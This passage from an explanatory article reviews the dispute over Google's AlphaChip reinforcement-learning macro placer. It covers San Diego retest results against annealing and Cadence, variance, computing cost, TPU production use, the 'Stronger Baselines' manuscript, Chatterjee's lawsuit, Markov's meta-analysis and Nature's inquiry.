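| AlphaChip pre-trained | 0.761 / 939 | 0.735 / 1,876 | 0.707 / 3,893 |
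| Annealing | 0.750 / 804 | 0.729 / 1,623 | 0.693 / 3,424 |
| Cadence | 0.946 / 745 | 0.951 / 1,510 | 0.992 / 3,049 |
| Human | 1.126 / 931 | 1.111 / 1,868 | 1.233 / 3,827 |

Annealing beat pre-trained AlphaChip on both measures at all three sizes. It used 14% less wire on the original design and 12% less on the largest version, where it finished in 10 hours, compared with 189 hours for AlphaChip.

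The largest version also provides the best evidence for Google's view of pre-training. Training from scratch failed in three attempts of 200 iterations each, but the system converged when it started from Google's model. It also converged when it started from a model that the San Diego team had pre-trained on smaller versions of the same design, although the resulting layout had 42% more wire than the one from Google's model.

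AlphaChip's layouts also held up slightly better than annealing's as the design grew. Four copies of a design should need about four times as much wire, so the group measured the excess over that:

excess = wirelength of the large version / (number of copies × wirelength of the original) − 1

This is 3,893 / (4 × 939) − 1, or about 3.7%, for AlphaChip and 6.4% for annealing. If that trend continued, AlphaChip might eventually catch up on much larger blocks, but three sizes of one design are too few to tell.

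The retest did not include DREAMPlace, a program that Google now recommends for positioning the standard-cell clusters instead of the simulated forces. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because they wanted to test the method in *Nature*, not later combinations with other techniques. The group had tried DREAMPlace in March 2023 with the older code and no pre-training. In the logged results at 45 nanometres, it made the final wires 19% longer on BlackParrot and 7% longer on MemPool Group, but improved total negative slack by 18% on both. Those runs can't show how DREAMPlace would work with the pre-trained model.

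### How much was chance?

Most of these comparisons rest on a single run of each method. To see how much the results vary, the group laid out Ariane at 7 nanometres nine times with AlphaChip trained from scratch and ten times with annealing. The mean proxy cost was 0.949 for AlphaChip and 0.926 for annealing, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 0.010 for both. Annealing's proxy cost had varied less than AlphaChip's in the 2023 study, but it no longer did, perhaps because AlphaChip trained for longer and annealing used fewer parallel programs.

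Annealing's finished layouts still varied less. Their routed wirelength averaged 898 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm, compared with 1,008 mm and 15 mm for AlphaChip. Annealing also had better timing on average, with 94 ns of total negative slack against AlphaChip's 160 ns, so AlphaChip's better timing in some single runs may not be dependable.

The main results seem to slightly understate how well Google's system performs. The group normally used Google's default seed, 333, and the three runs with that seed had the worst proxy costs of the nine.

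The group did not repeat its runs with the pre-trained model. If those runs vary by a similar amount, several of the narrow results are too close to show which method is better. Annealing won by 0.692 to 0.695 on Ariane at 12 nanometres, and AlphaChip's win on MemPool Group at the same node, by 0.943 to 0.956, is not much more certain. Annealing's lead of 0.09 to 0.14 on BlackParrot and its 14% advantage in wirelength on Google's Ariane are both far too large to be noise of this kind.

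### The cost of a layout

The gap in computing cost is much wider than the gap in quality. Cheng and colleagues counted each GPU as ten ordinary processors, as the *Nature* paper had done. Fine-tuning AlphaChip on BlackParrot at 45 nanometres took 64.01 hours on eight GPUs and 256 collectors:

(8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 ≈ 21,500 processor-hours

Annealing ran on 80 processors for 11.2 hours, or 896 processor-hours, about a twenty-fourth as many as AlphaChip used. The Cadence placer used fewer than three processor-hours. Cheng and colleagues cite Google Cloud prices from March 2025 of $33.06 an hour for AlphaChip's machines and $3.21 an hour for annealing's. At those prices, AlphaChip's layout would cost about $2,100 and annealing's about $36.

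The AlphaChip figure excludes Google's pre-training but includes San Diego's extended training, which a practical user might cut short. Google's hardware would also have finished sooner. If it ran 2.6 times as fast, the ratio on Ariane, the 64 hours would fall to about 25, still far longer than the six hours claimed in *Nature*.

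## Evidence from Google's own chips, Nature's inquiry and other critics

Google's best evidence for its method comes from its confidential TPU blocks, which the San Diego group could not test.

### Layouts in working chips

Goldie and colleagues list four Google chips that contain AlphaChip layouts. The TPU v5e, whose final design went to the manufacturer in August 2020, has 10. The v5p followed in September 2021 with 15, and Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, in October 2022 with 25. In March 2024 Google adopted seven more for Axion, its general-purpose data-centre processor. They add that AlphaChip beat the human experts by a wider margin in each TPU generation. Google measured this margin as the average reduction in wire length compared with its own engineers' layouts, according to Google DeepMind's September 2024 post *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*.

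The same post names one outside user, the chip designer MediaTek. According to Google DeepMind, MediaTek extended AlphaChip to speed up work on its most advanced chips and improved their power, performance and area. MediaTek's own statement describes "extending this technique in combination with the industry's best practices" but gives no measurements, so AlphaChip's share of the improvement is unclear. By contrast, Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, which sells competing design software, said in April 2026 that reinforcement learning in core design algorithms "hasn't really panned out".

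Production use shows that AlphaChip's layouts can meet the demands of a real chip, and very few placement papers include such evidence. It also suggests that Google's engineers found the layouts at least as good as the alternatives they had. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and one of the method's harshest critics, gives a less flattering explanation in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He argues that companies often use their own products even when better ones exist, and that most chips have some blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, so a mediocre layout of those blocks does little harm.

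Goldie and colleagues call this absurd. The TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and they say it took them a long time to win the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. Google's incentives make it unlikely that engineers would knowingly accept worse layouts in 25 blocks of one chip to support a research paper. But the engineers could have chosen AlphaChip over manual layouts without trying a strong annealing program, so its adoption doesn't show that it beats every older method.

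AlphaChip may also work better inside Google than elsewhere. Google pre-trains it on blocks from earlier TPUs, such as memory controllers and network blocks, and then uses it on the current generation. Markov points out that in the 2022 experiments by Yue and other Google researchers, pre-training on earlier versions of the same netlist improved the layouts somewhat, while pre-training on a variety of TPU blocks only saved time. If new TPU blocks closely resemble old ones, AlphaChip has an advantage that it lacks on an unfamiliar processor like BlackParrot. Markov treats such similarity as a possible flaw in the *Nature* experiments. It helps a company that redesigns the same kinds of block every few years, but it would weaken the *Nature* paper's claim that the system can apply its experience to new chips.

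### The blind comparison

In May 2020 Google compared its method with human experts and two leading commercial placers on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block's layout ranked the anonymous candidates by their final chip metrics. Seven layout experts then reviewed the rankings and ties before Google revealed which method had produced each layout. Google's method came first most often, followed by the human experts. It beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. It beat the other on 15, lost on one and tied on four.

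These margins are unlikely to be due to luck. If two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in 20, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 1 about one time in 1,900. The judges also looked at final chip metrics rather than proxy cost, on four times as many blocks as in the main *Nature* table. An engineer might have recognised the human layout of a familiar block, but that would hardly have affected the comparison between Google's method and the commercial tools.

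However, Goldie and colleagues published only the tallies and a short account of the judging, four years later. They do not name the commercial placers, give any measurements, or say how much effort went into setting up each tool. Nor do they say whether Google's method had already trained on any of the 20 blocks. They explain that standard licences forbid public comparisons with commercial software, though the San Diego group has published results for the Cadence placer. In any case, nobody outside Google could repeat the comparison without the TPU blocks. The result also conflicts with a former Google researcher's allegation, made in a lawsuit, that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before it submitted the *Nature* paper.

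### "Stronger Baselines"

That researcher, Satrajit Chatterjee, led a second Google team that tested the method in a 2022 manuscript, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement". The team included outside co-authors and could use Google's internal code and TPU blocks. It compared the method with annealing and RePlAce on 20 TPU blocks and on the 17 public circuits from 2004 that the San Diego group later used.

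According to Markov, the team gave annealing a better way of choosing starting positions, the same computing resources as the learning system, and the extra moves that the San Diego group later adopted. Annealing then usually reached a lower proxy cost in less time. Pre-training made little or no difference to the comparison.

Tests on the public circuits also showed a drawback of Google's grid. The system centres every macro on a grid cell, which spreads small macros apart and lengthens the wires between them. On a circuit called ibm10, Google's method scored 44.1 for wirelength and RePlAce scored 27.5, so Google's layout needed 60% more wire.

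In February 2022 a committee at Google refused to let the team publish. According to a sworn declaration quoted by Goldie and colleagues, the committee thought the manuscript's claims were "not scientifically backed by the experiments". The committee also noted that others had reproduced AlphaChip's original results, which cast doubt on the manuscript's figures for the same method. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee one-line scripts with which AlphaChip beat the manuscript's annealing program, and that they still don't know how the team got its numbers.

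Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that the committee was not independent, because subordinates of Jeff Dean, the senior author of the *Nature* paper, convened and chaired it. The only reproduction that Goldie and colleagues describe in detail also came from inside Google. The TF-Agents team, which builds reinforcement-learning software, repeated the *Nature* results first with the original code and then with its own version.

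Outsiders cannot tell which side is right about the TPU blocks without access to them. The manuscript has better support on the public circuits. The San Diego group wrote its own annealing program, which beat Google's released code on proxy cost in all 17 cases. A simple mistake by Chatterjee's team is therefore unlikely to explain the result on those circuits, although the San Diego runs had no pre-training.

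### The lawsuit

Google dismissed Chatterjee in March 2022. He sued for wrongful termination under California's whistleblower-protection law and alleged that the research involved fraud and scientific misconduct. His amended complaint of February 2023 described the true results as "decidedly mixed", according to Communications of the ACM. He also alleged that Google had used the research to help attract a $120 million cloud-computing deal, according to The Register's *Google's claims of super-human AI chip layout back under the microscope* (2023).

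Google stands by the paper. Goldie and colleagues quote a Google investigator's sworn statement that Chatterjee told her he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". In 2023 the court refused Google's request to dismiss the case, finding only that Chatterjee's account, if true, could amount to unlawful retaliation. The two sides filed a notice of settlement in May 2024, so the case ended without a finding on the research or his firing.

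### Markov's meta-analysis

*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) combines the results of "Stronger Baselines" and the San Diego study in what Markov called a meta-analysis, and contains no new experiments. *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version in late 2024. Markov argues that the two studies' agreement makes their findings more trustworthy because the teams had no members in common. He concludes that errors in "conduct, analysis and reporting" had substantially undermined the integrity of the *Nature* paper.

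Several of his technical points are sound. When the San Diego group ran Google's method repeatedly on Ariane and BlackParrot, the standard deviation of total negative slack was more than half its mean. The *Nature* table gives a single figure for each method and block, with no estimate of this variation. Some of its timing differences, including those that favour the human layouts, may therefore be noise.

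Markov's accusations of cherry-picking, misreporting and "likely data contamination" are supported by much less evidence. Contamination would mean that Google trained its system on the blocks it used for testing, or on near copies of them. Markov notes that Google has published neither its TPU blocks nor the data used to pre-train its model, so nobody can rule this out, but the lack of published data is not evidence that it happened. If the pre-trained model had already seen any of the public test designs, this should have helped AlphaChip in the San Diego retest, where annealing still produced shorter wires in most cases. Goldie and colleagues deny all misconduct and complain that many of the accusations first appear in the article's conclusions.

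They also accuse Markov of hiding two conflicts of interest. They say he co-wrote "Stronger Baselines", one of the two evaluations he was analysing, and that he admitted this in a LinkedIn post he later deleted. His article cites the manuscript as "Bae et al." and thanks its authors for their hard work, without mentioning any role of his own. The omission is serious because readers would take him for an outside judge of the manuscript.

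The second complaint is that Markov did not disclose his senior job at Synopsys. This is only partly fair, because the April 2024 version of his preprint names the job. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the magazine, has since attached an expression of concern to the article and is investigating its content and disclosures. The San Diego measurements do not depend on Markov or his article.

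### *Nature*'s inquiry

Kahng became the *Nature* paper's third reviewer in November 2020, well before his group tested the method. He asked for results on the public circuits from 2004, but the published paper did not include any. He nonetheless wrote the favourable commentary that *Nature* printed with the paper in June 2021. In it, he wrote that the results "can indeed seem magical" to people in the field and that he expected the industry to try to replicate them.

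Kahng's own group had reported its less favourable results by March 2023. Moshe Vardi of Rice University, a former editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, told the magazine that *Nature* should explain its decision to publish or retract the paper. Kahng declined to take a position and said the choice was up to the journal and Google's authors.

On 20 September 2023 *Nature* added a note to Google's paper, warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The journal retracted Kahng's commentary the next day. According to the retraction notice, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary*, Kahng had changed his assessment since publication because of new information about Google's methods. Google's paper remained published while the journal put it through a second round of peer review.

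Goldie and colleagues quote a message from April 2024 in which Karl Ziemelis, *Nature*'s chief physical sciences editor, told them the result of the journal's inquiry. He proposed an addendum instead of a correction, because "there is little that actually needs correcting". *Nature* published the Addendum on 26 September 2024 and removed the editor's note without explaining why.

According to Goldie and colleagues, the journal found Markov's concerns "entirely without merit". The sentence they quote from Ziemelis is more modest, but it still counts in their favour, since *Nature* had reviewed the disputed paper a second time and let its claims stand. However, the inquiry ended in April 2024, months before Google released its pre-trained model and well over a year before a journal accepted the San Diego retest, so the reviewers could not have considered the most thorough test of the method.

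The Addendum supplied some of the details that critics had found missing. It disclosed that the original experiments had used an initial placement from commercial software, and it included the test on a later TPU block in which omitting this step made little difference. A reader's comment on Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* objected that this block was too easy. Its total wire length was 4 to 12 times shorter than that of the original blocks, and its density was only about 24%, so even a careless layout might have done well, which makes this single test weak evidence that the initial placement didn't matter.

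The *Nature* paper had described Google's blocks as having up to a few hundred macros, but according to the wiki article *AlphaChip (controversy)*, the Addendum puts the maximum at 107 in pre-training and 131 in testing. Every test block therefore had fewer macros than Ariane, the smallest of San Diego's three designs. In the retest, AlphaChip was competitive with human experts on wire length for Ariane but did worse than them on the two larger designs. Google's success on its TPU blocks and AlphaChip's poor results in San Diego may both be real, at least in the comparison with human experts.

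The Addendum did not make the *Nature* experiments repeatable, because the gaps in the released data and code remained. Markov dismissed it as largely repeating the statement Goldie and Mirhoseini made in March 2023.

### Interests on each side

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a personal or commercial interest in it. Cheng and Kahng co-wrote RePlAce, one of the programs Google claimed to beat in its *Nature* paper. Kahng supervised Markov's doctorate in the 1990s, as Markov disclosed in his preprint, and they have co-written a textbook. Markov also helped create the public circuits from 2004, and his employer sells design software. Chatterjee was suing Google over his dismissal.

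Google's authors were defending their own result, and Google rents out its TPUs through its cloud business. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which builds on the ideas behind AlphaChip, so they now also have a commercial reason to defend the method.

Little suggests that loyalty to RePlAce shaped the San Diego findings. Google's method ranked slightly above RePlAce in the 2023 study, and Kahng had publicly praised the *Nature* paper before he tested its method.

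### Other benchmarks

Few outside tests cover Google's method directly. Patrick Madden of Binghamton University has tracked the performance of academic placement programs for more than 20 years. In 2024 he averaged their wire lengths over 18 chip designs and gave RePlAce, the best of them, a score of 1. Two versions of a Taiwanese program, NTUplace, scored 1.01 and 1.04, annealing scored 1.17, and Google's method scored 1.35, or 35% more wire than RePlAce. Madden took Google's figures from the San Diego group's work with the released code, so his ranking is not a separate replication.

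Other tests provide evidence about machine learning in placement more than about AlphaChip. In 2024, Wang and colleagues in China compared seven methods on 20 circuits, seven of which had macros. Markov says that RePlAce, DREAMPlace and AutoDMP led to better finished chips than the machine-learning methods did, but the team could not produce results for Google's method. Google's paper helped inspire a macro-placement contest in 2023. All but one of the entries relied on classical optimisation, and the exception, which used reinforcement learning to tune an annealing program, was not competitive.

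Google's researchers published results on public circuits in a 2021 follow-up, but those circuits came from a 2015 contest and had only a few macros each. Google and DeepMind did not provide any benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance when Communications of the ACM asked for them in 2024.
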